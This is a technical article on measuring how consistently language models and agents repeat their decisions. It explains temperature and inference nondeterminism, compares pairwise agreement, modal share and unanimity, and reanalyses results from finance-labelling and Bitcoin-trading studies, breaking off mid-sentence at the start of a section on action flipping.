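# Agreement metrics for the consistency of language-model decisions

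## What is compared when a model's decisions are repeated

People now use language models to decide things like which of two answers is better, whether a patient needs a repeat blood test, or whether to buy a stock today. A model may decide differently when given the same question twice. Agreement metrics measure how often it makes the same decision. Some of these metrics, such as the kappa coefficients, come from much older work on agreement between human raters.

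The simplest metric is the share of decisions on which two runs of the model chose the same option. It is easier to compute than to interpret, because it depends on what the researcher counts as the same decision and on how often the model chooses each option overall.

### A trading agent

An agent is a language model inside a software loop that gives it information, turns its reply into an action and carries the action out. Zhang, You and colleagues (2026) built a very simple one in *AlphaForgeBench*. For each day of 2025, their software gave a model the last 30 days of Bitcoin prices with some technical indicators, and asked it to choose buy, hold or sell. Buy put all the capital into Bitcoin, sell took it all out, and hold changed nothing. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the same three actions for eight US stocks in *Who Should Be on the Panel?*. In their system, several copies of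 one model advise a manager, and each copy is told to trade as a different well-known investor.

Four terms describe such an experiment:

- A **run** is one complete execution of a model or agent on a task. Here that means one pass through the year.
- A **step** is one decision point within a run, so one trading day.
- An **action** is the option chosen at a step, after software has reduced the model's output to a label.
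- A **setting** is everything the researcher holds fixed across repeats: the model, the prompt, the response format, the tools, and the sampling options that control how much chance enters the output.

Zhang and colleagues ran each model five times in each of two settings, which used different sampling options. Each run has about 365 steps.

A model produces text, and software has to read an action from it. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why agents vary, write this as A = Parse(Y), where Y is the generated text and A is the action. Two replies can argue for holding in quite different words and still parse to the same action, "hold". If parsing fails and the software fills in "hold" as a default label, two unusable replies will look like matching decisions.

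### Why repeats differ

The most obvious cause is sampling. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each token it computes a score z for every candidate. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, one of the sampling options. The software then draws the next token at random with those probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal give a toy example of a customer-support agent with four candidates, which score 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking a question and −1.0 for refusing. At temperature 1 the lookup has a probability of 63.7%, so more than a third of draws pick one of the other candidates. Its probability rises to 86.9% at temperature 0.5 and falls to 45.3% at temperature 2. Each drawn token becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next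 one, so an early difference in wording can lead to a different action.

Repeated runs on hosted services often differ even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the highest-scoring token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives the best explanation. Computers round the result of each addition, so the sum of a long list of numbers depends slightly on the order of adding. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects that order. How busy the server is therefore affects the last digits of a model's scores. This usually doesn't change the text, but when the top two scores are close, the small difference can make the software pick the other token, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) also points out.

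Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, asked a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different completions. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab used numerical routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical. These routines are slower. In a test on a smaller model, the default software took 26 seconds and the faster of two deterministic versions took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) later reported an average slowdown of about 34% for a similar option in the serving software SGLang.

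Some models don't support a temperature of zero. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which gave language models a graduate economics exam, set the temperature to zero on every call. OpenAI's interface rejects that setting for its reasoning models, but the same call succeeds through the intermediary OpenRouter. According to DeepSeek's documentation, its reasoning model accepts the parameter and ignores it. So a paper can report temperature zero in good faith even though the model's answers came from ordinary sampling.

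*Beyond Unit Tests* (2026) gives an idea of what this can do to a practical task. Its authors had four OpenAI models grade the homework of 23 students five times over. With gpt-4.1, which allows temperature zero, none of the confidence labels attached to individual questions changed between runs. With gpt-5, which in that study required a temperature of at least 1, 7.9% of them did. (The two models differ in much else, so temperature may not explain all of the gap.)

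Repeats can be almost perfect when the researcher controls the server. Yang and colleagues ran the open model gpt-oss-120b on local machines, at temperature zero and with deterministic serving. Identical prompts produced identical replies in over 99.8% of calls, even between runs weeks apart. Agreement was lower for the Bitcoin agent of Zhang and colleagues, which used commercial models. At temperature zero, any two runs of gemini-3-pro-preview chose the same action on 36% to 48% of days. The smaller gemini-3-flash-preview averaged 85.3%.

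The two studies used different models, prompts and markets, so hosting may not explain the whole contrast. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of shared traffic by testing two small models on one local machine. They sent clinical prompts at temperature zero in twelve combinations of model, prompt and seed option, 20 times each. When the machine handled one request at a time, every combination gave 20 identical completions. When other requests shared the machine, four of the twelve gave more than one completion. The effect can be small. Each of those four gave only two or three different completions in 20 calls, and for a prompt about a deteriorating patient, the variants all named the same urgent action.

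The decisions of an agent with live tools can also vary because a web page changes, a database gains a row, or a call times out. Trading is a convenient example partly because a test on recorded prices removes these causes. The agent's own earlier actions can still cause variation. If the prompt lists its current holdings, a different action on Monday leads to a different prompt on Tuesday.

### Three questions that are easy to mix up

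To test whether a model makes the same decision each time in one setting, a researcher runs that setting several times and compares the actions with each other, so no answer key is needed.

*Does the model make the same decisions in two settings?* The evaluator deliberately changes something, such as the wording of the prompt or the temperature. The answer to the previous question still matters, because some of the disagreement between settings comes from the model's inconsistency within each one.

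*Is the model right?* This takes an outside standard, such as a correct answer or what the market did next.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use "consistency" for behavior under identical conditions and "robustness" for performance under changed ones, and treat both as separate from average accuracy. Their score for consistent outcomes on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0. Agents that always succeed and agents that always fail both score 1, as they should on a measure of consistency, so a high score doesn't show that an agent performs well.

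The opposite mistake is to treat steady accuracy as evidence of steady decisions. *MemCode* (2026), a paper on memory for agents, repeated a test of 1,540 questions six times at temperature zero and found that overall accuracy varied by only 0.84 percentage points. Two of the runs got 1,200 and 1,199 questions right, but the run with 1,199 did worse on questions about time and better on two other kinds, so the two runs can't have been right on the same questions. Finding out how many answers changed requires comparing the runs question by question.

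### The level of comparison

Suppose one run buys 100 shares and another buys 500. They agree if only the action's name is compared, but disagree if its arguments, the details needed to carry it out, are compared too. If both end the day with a profit, a benchmark that scores only the final result may record no difference.

The same runs can look consistent or inconsistent depending on whether the tool names, the arguments or the final replies are compared. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) had six models each do 19 office-type tasks ten times at temperature 1, using tools such as a calendar and an email program. The average similarity was 0.87 for the sequences of tool names and 0.69 for the arguments, but the final written replies matched exactly less than 5% of the time. Part of this spread comes from the formulas, because the scores for tools and arguments give credit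 for partial overlap and an exact match gives none.

Models that write no prose have the same problem. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tests five hosted "decision models", which pick from a fixed list of options and attach a probability to the choice, by sending each the same set of comparisons twice. Four repeated every choice and the fifth repeated 96%. One model returned exactly the same probabilities every time, another never did, and Jev 1.14 did so for 36% of pairs while repeating all of its choices. The shifts in probability were small (0.014 on average for Jev). They don't matter to someone who uses only the choice, but they might to someone whose system calls in a human whenever the probability drops below a cutoff.

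Comparing only pass-or-fail verdicts can hide differences in a model's medical decisions. Bellibatlu and colleagues had agents place orders in a simulated medical record system, running each task five times with identical inputs. One model, Llama-3.1-8B at temperature 0.7, placed an order in at least one run on 43 tasks, and its orders differed between runs on all 43. On 22 of those tasks, the benchmark still gave all five runs the same verdict, which was a fail in nearly every case.

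Comparing the orders themselves still requires deciding which differences count. When Bellibatlu and colleagues compared clinical content, they treated two referrals with the same procedure code as the same even if one was labeled "Orthopaedic" and the other "Orthopedic". Counting such referrals as different would have raised the number of tasks with differing content from 0 to 10 out of 21 for the same model at a temperature close to zero. They did count a difference in the address to which the agent sent an order. That also looks like a technicality, so they tried both addresses on a real record server, which created the order at one and rejected it at the other. A stricter rule isn't automatically better, because a difference matters only if it has consequences.

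Researchers have to settle all this before they compute a score. Otherwise they can too easily look at results at several levels and report the most flattering one.

Even buy, hold and sell decisions can be compared either by label or by the position they produce. In both trading studies the portfolio is either fully invested or fully in cash, so an agent that already owns the stock ends up in the same position whether it answers "buy" or "hold". Only a comparison of labels counts those two answers as a disagreement. The example below uses labels because they are closer to what the model decided.

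### Two runs over 200 days

A hypothetical trading agent runs twice in the same setting, over the same 200 days. In each run, it holds on 180 days, buys on 10 and sells on 10. The two runs are identical if only these totals are compared.

The two runs' decisions don't always match day by day. Both runs hold on 167 days. Only the first trades on 13 days, and only the second trades on another 13. Both trade on the remaining 7 days; they both buy on 3, both sell on 2, and take opposite sides on 2, once in each direction. The table gives the number of days for each combination.

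| | Run 2 buys | Run 2 holds | Run 2 sells | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Run 1 buys** | 3 | 6 | 1 | 10 |
| **Run 1 holds** | 6 | 167 | 7 | 180 |
| **Run 1 sells** | 1 | 7 | 2 | 10 |
| **Total** | 10 | 180 | 10 | 200 |

The matching days lie on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. Adding them up and dividing by the number of days gives the raw agreement:

(3 + 167 + 2) / 200 = 172 / 200 = 86%

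Of those 172 matching days, 167 are days on which neither run traded.

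## Pairwise agreement between runs of one decision

Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs of runs that choose the same action on a given day. With more than two runs, some pairs can match while others don't. Suppose the trading agent runs five times, and on one Tuesday three runs hold and two buy. The five runs form 10 pairs. The holds make 3 matching pairs and the buys make 1, so pairwise agreement is 4/10, or 40%.

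In general, if k runs make the same decision and n_a of them choose action a, then

pairwise agreement = Σ_a n_a(n_a − 1)/2 ÷ k(k − 1)/2

Wang and Wang (2025) use the same three-to-two split as their worked example in *Assessing Consistency and Reproducibility in the Outputs of Large Language Models*. They ran OpenAI models 50 times on finance and accounting tasks, which gives 1,225 pairs of runs.

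A researcher can score many decisions by averaging the agreement on each decision, or by finding the share of decisions on which each pair of runs matched and averaging over the pairs. The two averages are always equal, because both count every match once and divide by the same total, but the spread around them can be very different. When GPT-4o-mini labeled 10,000 sentences as forward-looking or not, the average was 99.0%. The 1,225 pairs of runs ranged only from 98.7% to 99.3%, while individual sentences ranged from 49% to 100%. A sentence scores 49% when 25 runs give it one label and 25 give it the other, so an average of 99% can include sentences that the model labels no more consistently than chance.

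### The expected value

Suppose that the model chooses action a with probability p_a, and that the runs are independent. The chance that two runs both choose a is then p_a × p_a. Adding up over the actions gives the chance that the two runs match:

expected pairwise agreement = Σ_a p_a²

The expected average agreement over pairs doesn't depend on the number of runs. Every pair has the same expected agreement, so the average does too, even when pairs share a run. *GraphACM* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves the same result for agents, comparing actions that different runs took in the same situation.

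An agent that holds with probability 0.80, buys with probability 0.15 and sells with probability 0.05 has an expected agreement of 0.64 + 0.0225 + 0.0025 = 0.665. Squaring shrinks small probabilities proportionally the most, so selling contributes almost nothing. If the agent never sold and bought 20% of the time instead, the score would rise only to 0.68.

Researchers have rediscovered this sum many times under different names. Ecologists call it the Simpson index and use it to measure species diversity, and economists call it the Herfindahl-Hirschman index and use it to measure market competition (Busa-Fekete and Syed, 2025, *Near-optimal algorithms for private estimation and sequential testing of collision probability*). Its negative logarithm is the Rényi entropy of order two.

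An entropy measures how widely a distribution is spread. It is zero if the model always chooses the same action, and it grows as the probability spreads over more actions. This one is easier to interpret when converted to 1 divided by the expected agreement, which is the number of equally likely actions that would give the same agreement. For a fair coin it is 2, and for the agent above it is 1/0.665, or about 1.5. Busa-Fekete and Syed point out that the better-known Shannon entropy is harder to estimate because the number of samples required grows with the number of options, which isn't true of the sum of squares.

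Squaring the observed shares and adding them up gives too high a figure for the three-to-two split, 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 instead of 0.40. This is because it in effect pairs each run with itself, and a run always matches itself. The error shrinks as the number of runs grows, but with five runs it is large. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, subtract the sum of squared shares from 1 to get "IID mismatch", one of their measures of how much a model's answers vary when a question is reworded. Their separate "mismatch rate" is how often the answer to the original wording differs from the majority answer.

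### Modal share and unanimity

Two other common scores are modal share, which is the share of runs that chose the most common action, and unanimity, which records whether all the runs chose the same action. The average of unanimity over many decisions is the share of decisions on which all the runs agreed.

For the agent with probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, pairwise agreement is 0.665, the true modal share is 0.80, and the chance that five runs are unanimous is 0.80⁵ + 0.15⁵ + 0.05⁵, or about 0.33. The same agent's consistency score therefore depends on the definition used.

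Pairwise agreement is the chance that two analysts who each run the agent once get the same action. Modal share is the chance that a single run gives the agent's most common action. Unanimity matters to someone who acts only when every run agrees, a rule that *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) tests with three runs.

Authors use the same few words for different scores, so a reader who sees "80% agreement" has to look up the formula. Mehta's "agreement score" and the "consistency" in *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), which asks each question five times, are both the modal share.

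One score can sometimes be roughly converted into another. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, prove that expected pairwise agreement lies between the square of the true modal share and the modal share itself. If the modal share is 0.80, expected pairwise agreement is at least 0.64 and at most 0.68, which it reaches when the remaining 20% all goes to one action. A pairwise agreement of 0.80 on one decision requires a modal share of about 0.89, so an agent with 80% pairwise agreement is much more consistent than one with an 80% modal share.

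### More runs, different scores

The scores depend on the number of runs. For example, three tosses of a fair coin all match a quarter of the time and split two to one the rest of the time.

- The expected modal share is ¼ × 1 + ¾ × ⅔ = 0.75, although the true value is 0.5.
- The expected pairwise agreement is ¼ × 1 + ¾ × ⅓ = 0.5, which is correct.
- The chance of unanimity is 0.25.

Modal share is biased upward because the researcher identifies the most common action after seeing the results, and which action is most common depends partly on chance. Khanbayov and Kurban prove that this bias occurs with any finite number of runs, unless the model always gives the same answer. With a single run, modal share is always 100%.

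The table gives the expected scores for the coin and for the agent with probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05.

| Runs | Coin: pairwise | Coin: modal | Coin: unanimous | Agent: pairwise | Agent: modal | Agent: unanimous |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.665 | 0.83 | 0.665 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.665 | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.665 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
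| 10 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.002 | 0.665 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.56 | under 0.001 | 0.665 | 0.80 | under 0.001 |

Using few runs inflates the agent's modal share only slightly but badly inflates that of the coin, which is less consistent. The measured gap between them is therefore too small.

The lowest possible modal share also changes with the number of runs. *Do LLMs Have Values?* notes that it is 1/N for N runs, so 20% for five runs and 10% for ten. The share is this low only when every run gives a different answer. With only two labels, at least three of five runs must match, so the modal share can't fall below 60%.

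Pairwise agreement is right on average for any number of runs, but it can be far off for a single decision with few runs. With three runs, it can only be 0, ⅓ or 1. It becomes useful when averaged over many decisions or calculated from many runs of one decision.

Unanimity can only fall as a researcher adds runs, because each new run may produce a different label. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) gives the example of a model that chooses one label 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. Three runs are unanimous 73% of the time, and eight runs about 43%.

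In the same paper, agents handled 50 synthetic data problems, such as a negative trade price, and had to fix the record, escalate it or quarantine it. GPT-OSS 20B, running locally, and Claude Sonnet 4, running on a hosted service, were each unanimous on 84% of the problems. But GPT-OSS had eight runs per problem and Sonnet had three, so there were many more chances for GPT-OSS's runs to disagree.

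The published figures are enough to put limits on pairwise agreement. With three runs, a problem without unanimity has either one matching pair out of three or none, so Sonnet's pairwise agreement must lie between 84% and 89%. With eight runs and three labels, the lowest possible score on such a problem is 25% and the highest is 75%, which comes from a seven-to-one split. That puts GPT-OSS between 88% and 96%. GPT-OSS was probably the more consistent of the two, despite the identical scores. (Some of its matches may come from the software, which used "quarantine" as its default label, and the logs don't separate defaults from real choices.)

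Khatchadourian lists the numbers of runs next to the scores and advises matching the numbers of runs before comparing systems. If the individual actions are available, a researcher can do this without new runs by taking every set of three from the eight GPT-OSS runs and averaging their unanimity. Without the individual actions, scores that use different definitions can't be compared directly, and neither can modal shares or unanimity rates from different numbers of runs.

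The same problem can arise within a single score. Faghih and colleagues report that up to 47% of their sets of reworded questions received conflicting labels. This figure is 1 minus unanimity, calculated across wordings instead of runs. They discard rewordings that fail a check on meaning, so the sets can differ in size, and a larger set has more chances to contain a conflict.

### Two labels agree more easily than five

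Two runs that each pick between two labels at random, with equal chances, agree 50% of the time. With five labels, they agree 20% of the time. For the Bitcoin agent, which has three actions, chance agreement is 33%, and gemini-3-pro-preview scored 36% to 48%.

Pairwise agreement depends on how a model spreads its choices across the available labels. Extra labels allow a wider spread, but a model that always chooses the same one of five labels still has perfect agreement.

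Merging labels can never lower raw agreement, because two runs that matched before still match. In the example of 200 trading days, merging "buy" and "sell" into "trade" raises raw agreement from 86% to 87%, because the two days on which the runs took opposite sides now count as matches, even though these were the worst disagreements. Faghih and colleagues reduce answers to factual questions to "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted", so two different wrong answers get the same label. That is fine for studying whether correctness is stable, but it would overstate how often the model gives the same answer.

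Wang and Wang's earnings forecasts show how large the effect can be. For each of 1,000 companies, the model predicted in one reply whether earnings would rise or fall and the amount to three decimal places. GPT-4o gave the same direction in all 50 runs for 94.9% of companies, so it was very consistent for an investor who only needs the direction. It gave the same amount in all 50 runs for 29.2% of companies, though the amounts from two runs differed by only about 2% on average.

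### Fifty runs of finance and accounting tasks

Wang and Wang made their 50 runs between late December 2024 and mid-February 2025, at temperature zero and with a different seed each time. They used GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, and collected more than 3.4 million outputs. These models are now several generations old, so current models may score differently.

In the classification tasks, the model marked sentences from annual reports as forward-looking or not. It labeled the sentiment of news, annual reports and earnings calls as positive, neutral or negative. It also rated statements by the committee that sets US interest rates on a five-point scale from "dovish" (favoring lower rates) to "hawkish" (favoring higher ones). For the summaries, the model wrote free text, and FinBERT, a separate fixed program, then labeled the tone.

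The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini, the only model that did every task listed. The chance column is the sum of the squared label shares, which is roughly how often two runs would agree if each assigned labels at random in those proportions.

| Task | Labels | Most common label | Chance agreement | Pairwise agreement | Unanimous over 50 runs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Forward-looking or not | 2 | 76% | 63% | 99.0% | 96.2% |
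| Earnings up or down | 2 | 55% | 50% | 99.3% | 97.3% |
| Sentiment: news | 3 | 44% | 38% | 97.8% | 88.3% |
| Sentiment: annual reports | 3 | 51% | 38% | 98.0% | 92.5% |
| Sentiment: earnings-call presentations | 3 | 64% | 48% | 98.7% | 95.1% |
| Sentiment: earnings-call answers | 3 | 55% | 44% | 98.6% | 93.8% |
| Interest-rate statements | 5 | 33% | 23% | 88.9% | 55.7% |
| Tone of annual-report summaries | 3 | 68% | 53% | 84.4% | 48.1% |
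| Tone of presentation summaries | 3 | 94% | 88% | 95.6% | 82.2% |

The two binary tasks have the highest agreement, probably because they have few labels and those labels are unevenly distributed. In the forward-looking task, one of the two labels covers three quarters of the sentences. Labeling at random in those proportions would already produce 63% agreement, compared with 23% for the interest-rate statements.

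Differences in chance agreement do not explain most of the gap in consistency between the two tasks. On the forward-looking task, chance alone would produce disagreement in 37% of comparisons, and the model's runs disagreed in 1%. On the interest-rate task, the figures are 77% and 11%. Observed disagreement was thus less than 3% of the chance level on the first task and about 14% on the second. Wang and Wang's kappa coefficients, which measure agreement above chance, are 0.97 and 0.86. If label count and skew explained the whole gap, the two coefficients would be about equal.

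The earnings task is even better evidence that label skew doesn't explain the high agreement. Its two labels are almost evenly balanced, so a model can't score well by mostly giving one label, but pairwise agreement was still 99.3%. The annual-report sentences allow a fairly close comparison of label counts, because Wang and Wang selected them in the same way for both tasks. Agreement was 99.0% with two labels and 98.0% with three. The question also differed between the tasks, so the one-point gap may not be due to the extra label.

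The low score on interest-rate statements is more likely due to overlap between the labels. "Mostly dovish" and "mostly hawkish" had the lowest agreement of the five labels, at 84.9% and 87.2%. Merging "mostly dovish" with "dovish" and "mostly hawkish" with "hawkish" would show how much of the disagreement is between adjacent labels.

Skew matters much more for the summaries. Tone agreement was 11 points higher for presentations than for annual reports, but 94% of the presentation summaries were positive. Kappa was slightly lower for presentations (0.65) than for annual reports (0.68). Wang and Wang say the imbalance probably contributes to the high agreement. The annual-report summaries had lower agreement than any of the sentiment tasks, even though they had the same number of labels and a more dominant label. Writing a new text each time seems to allow more variation than labeling a fixed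 one.

The size of these gaps depends heavily on the choice of score. Between the forward-looking task and the interest-rate task, the gap is 7 points in modal share, 10 points in pairwise agreement and 41 points in unanimity. One or two odd runs may account for part of the unanimity gap. On the interest-rate statements, half of all run pairs agreed on between 89.3% and 90.8% of sentences, but the worst pair agreed on only 71.8%. Unanimity can't be higher than the agreement of the worst pair, so those two runs alone capped it at 71.8%. They affected pairwise agreement much less, because each run is in only 49 of the 1,225 pairs.

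Wang and Wang also compare the models with finance experts, five to eight of whom labelled each news sentence. GPT-4o-mini had a higher modal share than the experts on 52.5% of sentences and a lower one on 4.8%. This is weak evidence that the model is more consistent than an expert, because it compares repeated runs of one model with labels from several people who may hold different views. A fairer test would have the same expert label the same sentence again, or compare the experts with a group of different models.

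Running the model several times and taking a vote can make its labels more consistent. The agent with probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 holds in 80% of single runs, but in a vote of three, holding wins a majority 90% of the time. Wang and Wang tested voting on the interest-rate sentences that had received more than one label. With votes of up to five runs, GPT-4o-mini's modal share rose from about 82% to 91%. They also tried votes of up to 20 runs, but the results for large votes are probably inflated because they drew every vote from the same 50 outputs, so two votes of 20 share eight outputs on average.

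Voting didn't always make the labels more accurate. On news sentences where the runs disagreed, it raised GPT-4o-mini's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, from about 0.75 to 0.84, but lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's from about 0.29 to below 0.23.

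## Step-wise agreement over a sequence of decisions

Step-wise agreement is agreement across runs, calculated separately at each step. For example, the runs of a trading agent that makes a decision every day may agree for months and then disagree for weeks. Plotting step-wise agreement against the date shows when the runs disagreed, while an average for the whole year hides this.

A researcher first has to know which steps to compare. In daily trading, they can match steps by date, comparing March 3 in one run with March 3 in every other run, although the agent's holdings may differ by then.

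### Five runs on one day

Suppose four of five runs hold on a given day and the fifth buys. Six of the ten pairs of runs match, so pairwise agreement is 0.6. The modal share is 0.8, and the runs are not unanimous.

Some researchers use Jaccard similarity instead, which is the number of items that sets have in common divided by the number of different items they contain in total. To apply it here, they have to treat each run's action as a set with one member. There are two ways to go on from there, and they give different answers:

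- Compare all five sets at once. No action appears in all five, and two different actions appear somewhere, so the score is 0/2 = 0. This version is just unanimity under another name.
- Compare the sets two at a time and average. Two holds score 1/1 and a hold and a buy score 0/2, so the average is 0.6. This version is just pairwise agreement.

The table shows every way in which five runs can split over three actions.

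| Split | Pairwise agreement, or Jaccard averaged over pairs | Modal share | Unanimity, or Jaccard over all five |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 4–1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 3–2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 3–1–1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 2–2–1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |

Jaccard similarity is more useful when a step involves several items. Yagubyan uses it to compare the arguments of tool calls at the same step of two runs. Two calendar entries with the same date but different times share one of three distinct arguments, so they score 1/3. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026), which covers ways to estimate an agent's uncertainty, applies Jaccard to the set of action types that each run used at any point. Two trading runs that each bought, held and sold at least once during the year would match perfectly, even if they never did the same thing on the same day.

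### Averaging over days or over pairs

Researchers often show the same data both as a heatmap, with one cell for each pair of runs, and as a curve over time. If both use pairwise matches, they have the same mean, just as the average over sentences equals the average over pairs of runs in a labeling task.

Let m_ij(t) be 1 if runs i and j chose the same action on day t, and 0 otherwise. With T days and P pairs of runs, the agreement on one day and the agreement of one pair are

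S_t = (1/P) Σ_{i<j} m_ij(t)

A_ij = (1/T) Σ_t m_ij(t)

The curve plots S_t and the heatmap shows A_ij. The mean of the curve is

(1/T) Σ_t S_t = (1/TP) Σ_t Σ_{i<j} m_ij(t) = (1/P) Σ_{i<j} [(1/T) Σ_t m_ij(t)] = (1/P) Σ_{i<j} A_ij

which is the mean of the heatmap. The middle step only changes the order of adding, so the result holds however the runs or days depend on each other.

The heatmap shows which runs disagreed, and the curve shows when. Suppose five runs trade for ten days, and four always match while the fifth never matches any of them. Every day is a four-to-one split, so the curve is flat at 0.6 and looks uninformative. The heatmap has six cells at 1 and four at 0, and all four zeros involve the fifth run, so something probably went wrong in that run.

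Suppose instead that all five runs match for the first five days. On each of the next five days, they split into groups of two, two and one, with the groups changing so that each pair matches on exactly one of those days. Every cell of the heatmap is 0.6. The curve drops from 1 to 0.2 on the sixth day, so a researcher would look at what happened in the market that day. The overall mean is 0.6 in both examples.

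The mean over days and the mean over pairs of runs can differ if some actions are missing. Suppose three runs trade for two days. The first two runs match on both days, while the third disagrees with them on the first day and crashes before the second. Step-wise agreement is 1/3 on the first day and 1 on the second, with a mean of 2/3. The three pairs score 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 1/3. Weighting each day by its number of pairs, and each pair by the number of days it shares, makes the two means equal again. Filling the gap with "hold" would also make them equal, but it would add a decision the model never made.

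### The Bitcoin experiment

Zhang and colleagues used both displays for their Bitcoin agent. They wanted to show that asking a model for an action every day makes a benchmark unreliable, because their own proposal is to have the model write a trading program once and let the program make all the decisions. They set transaction costs to zero and kept the prompt and data the same for every model.

The paper's appendix mentions seven models at one point, but it names and gives results for only six. All six came out between September and December 2025, so they are about a year old, and newer models may behave differently.

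Zhang and colleagues describe their step-wise score as the Jaccard similarity of the actions across the five runs, but their numbers don't fit Jaccard, whether it compares all five runs at once or in pairs. At temperature zero, gpt-5.2 scored 88.2%, and its runs disagreed on 39.9% of days. Comparing all five runs at once would score each of those days 0, for an average of 60.1%. Comparing pairs would score each at most 0.6, for an average of at most 84.0%. Modal share, the fraction of runs that chose the most common action, can be as high as 0.8 on a day with disagreement, which allows an average of up to 92.0%. The same calculation rules out both versions of Jaccard for the DeepSeek, Grok and Claude models at both temperatures, and modal share fits every time.

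The results for gemini-3-pro-preview also suggest that the step-wise score is a modal share. Its step-wise average at temperature zero was 61.4%, but its pairs of runs matched on only 36% to 48% of days. If the step-wise score were an average of pairwise matches, it would have to fall within that range.

Zhang and colleagues' step-wise agreement score is therefore probably modal share. They also give 88.2% as the mean *pairwise* agreement of gpt-5.2, which is impossible if its runs disagreed on 39.9% of days. They may have reported the same modal share under both names, and the 85.3% for gemini-3-flash-preview is probably a modal share too. Comparing that 85.3% with the 36% to 48% for gemini-3-pro-preview exaggerates the gap between the two models, because the modal share of gemini-3-pro-preview was 61.4%.

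The true pairwise agreement can be estimated from the modal share. On a day when the five runs disagree, pairwise agreement is 0.2 below the modal share, or 0.3 below for a three-one-one split. For gpt-5.2, the modal share averages 88.2% and the runs disagree on 39.9% of days, so pairwise agreement is at most 88.2 − 0.2 × 39.9 = 80.2%. It is at least 78.3%, which assumes as many three-one-one splits as the figures allow. For gemini-3-pro-preview, the upper limit is 42.3%, which fits well with the individual pairs' range of 36% to 48%.

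The table gives the reported scores, interpreted as modal shares, and the pairwise agreement they imply. The range for gemini-3-flash-preview is wider because Zhang and colleagues don't report its share of days with disagreement.

| Model | Share of holds | Modal share, T = 0 | Modal share, T = 0.7 | Days with disagreement, T = 0 | Days with disagreement, T = 0.7 | Implied pairwise agreement, T = 0 |
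|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| gpt-5.2 | over 80% | 88.2% | 87.5% | 39.9% | 40.3% | 78–80% |
| gemini-3-flash-preview | about 80% | 85.3% | 81.4% | not given | not given | 71–80% |
| deepseek-v3.2 | 75–80% | 83.9% | 67.9% | 53.7% | 85.9% | 70–73% |
| claude-sonnet-4.5 | about 75% | 78.0% | 79.0% | 65.8% | 69.0% | 60–65% |
| grok-4.1-fast | 55–60% | 76.7% | 73.0% | 88.4% | 77.6% | 56–59% |
| gemini-3-pro-preview | most decisions | 61.4% | 59.4% | 95.7% | not given | 33–42% |

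This correction strengthens the main conclusion of Zhang and colleagues. Even the most consistent model's decisions differed between two runs on about one day in five, at a temperature that is supposed to remove randomness.

Raising the temperature to 0.7 clearly made deepseek-v3.2 less consistent. It had little effect on gpt-5.2, but this would also happen if the service ignored the temperature setting. The effect on claude-sonnet-4.5 is unclear, because the text gives 79.0% as its step-wise agreement at the higher temperature and 70.9% as its pairwise agreement.

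Zhang and colleagues also combined the five runs at each temperature into one series of daily actions. The two series matched on 93% of days for gpt-5.2 and 55% for gemini-3-pro-preview. For gpt-5.2, this is much higher than the agreement between two single runs at temperature zero, presumably because combining runs removes some of the random variation.

Most of the models chose to hold rather than trade at most steps. Zhang and colleagues call this a conservative bias and conclude that it didn't make the results stable. Runs of gpt-5.2 at temperature zero ended the year with results between a 5% gain and a 20% loss. They note that gemini-3-flash-preview had a stable overall strategy but varied in the timing of its rare trades. A large share of holds raises the agreement scores, and Zhang and colleagues don't adjust for this.

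One day's disagreement can greatly affect returns, because a hold keeps whatever position the last trade left. If one run sells in February and another doesn't, the second stays invested in Bitcoin until it next sells. Both may then answer "hold" every day for a month and agree perfectly, while only the second loses money.

The step-wise curve for gemini-3-flash-preview often fell as the year went on. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to small early differences that accumulate. This would require the model's input to reflect its earlier actions, but the prompt they describe contains prices and technical indicators, with no holdings or past trades. If that was the whole prompt, every run received the same input each day, and an early difference couldn't have changed later answers. The curve may have fallen because the later market was harder to read.

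### Flipping from one day to the next

An agent can also be inconsistent within a single run, for example by buying on Monday, selling on Tuesday and buying again on Wednesday. Zhang and colleagues call this action flipping and treat it as part of the same problem as disagreement between runs. However, either can occur without the other. Two runs that alternate in step between buying and selling agree every day despite constant flipping, while a run that always buys and a run that always holds never agree, even though neither flips.

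Measuring flipping requires only one run. *Herculean* (2026), a benchmark for financial agents, uses a switch rate, which is the share of consecutive actions that differ:

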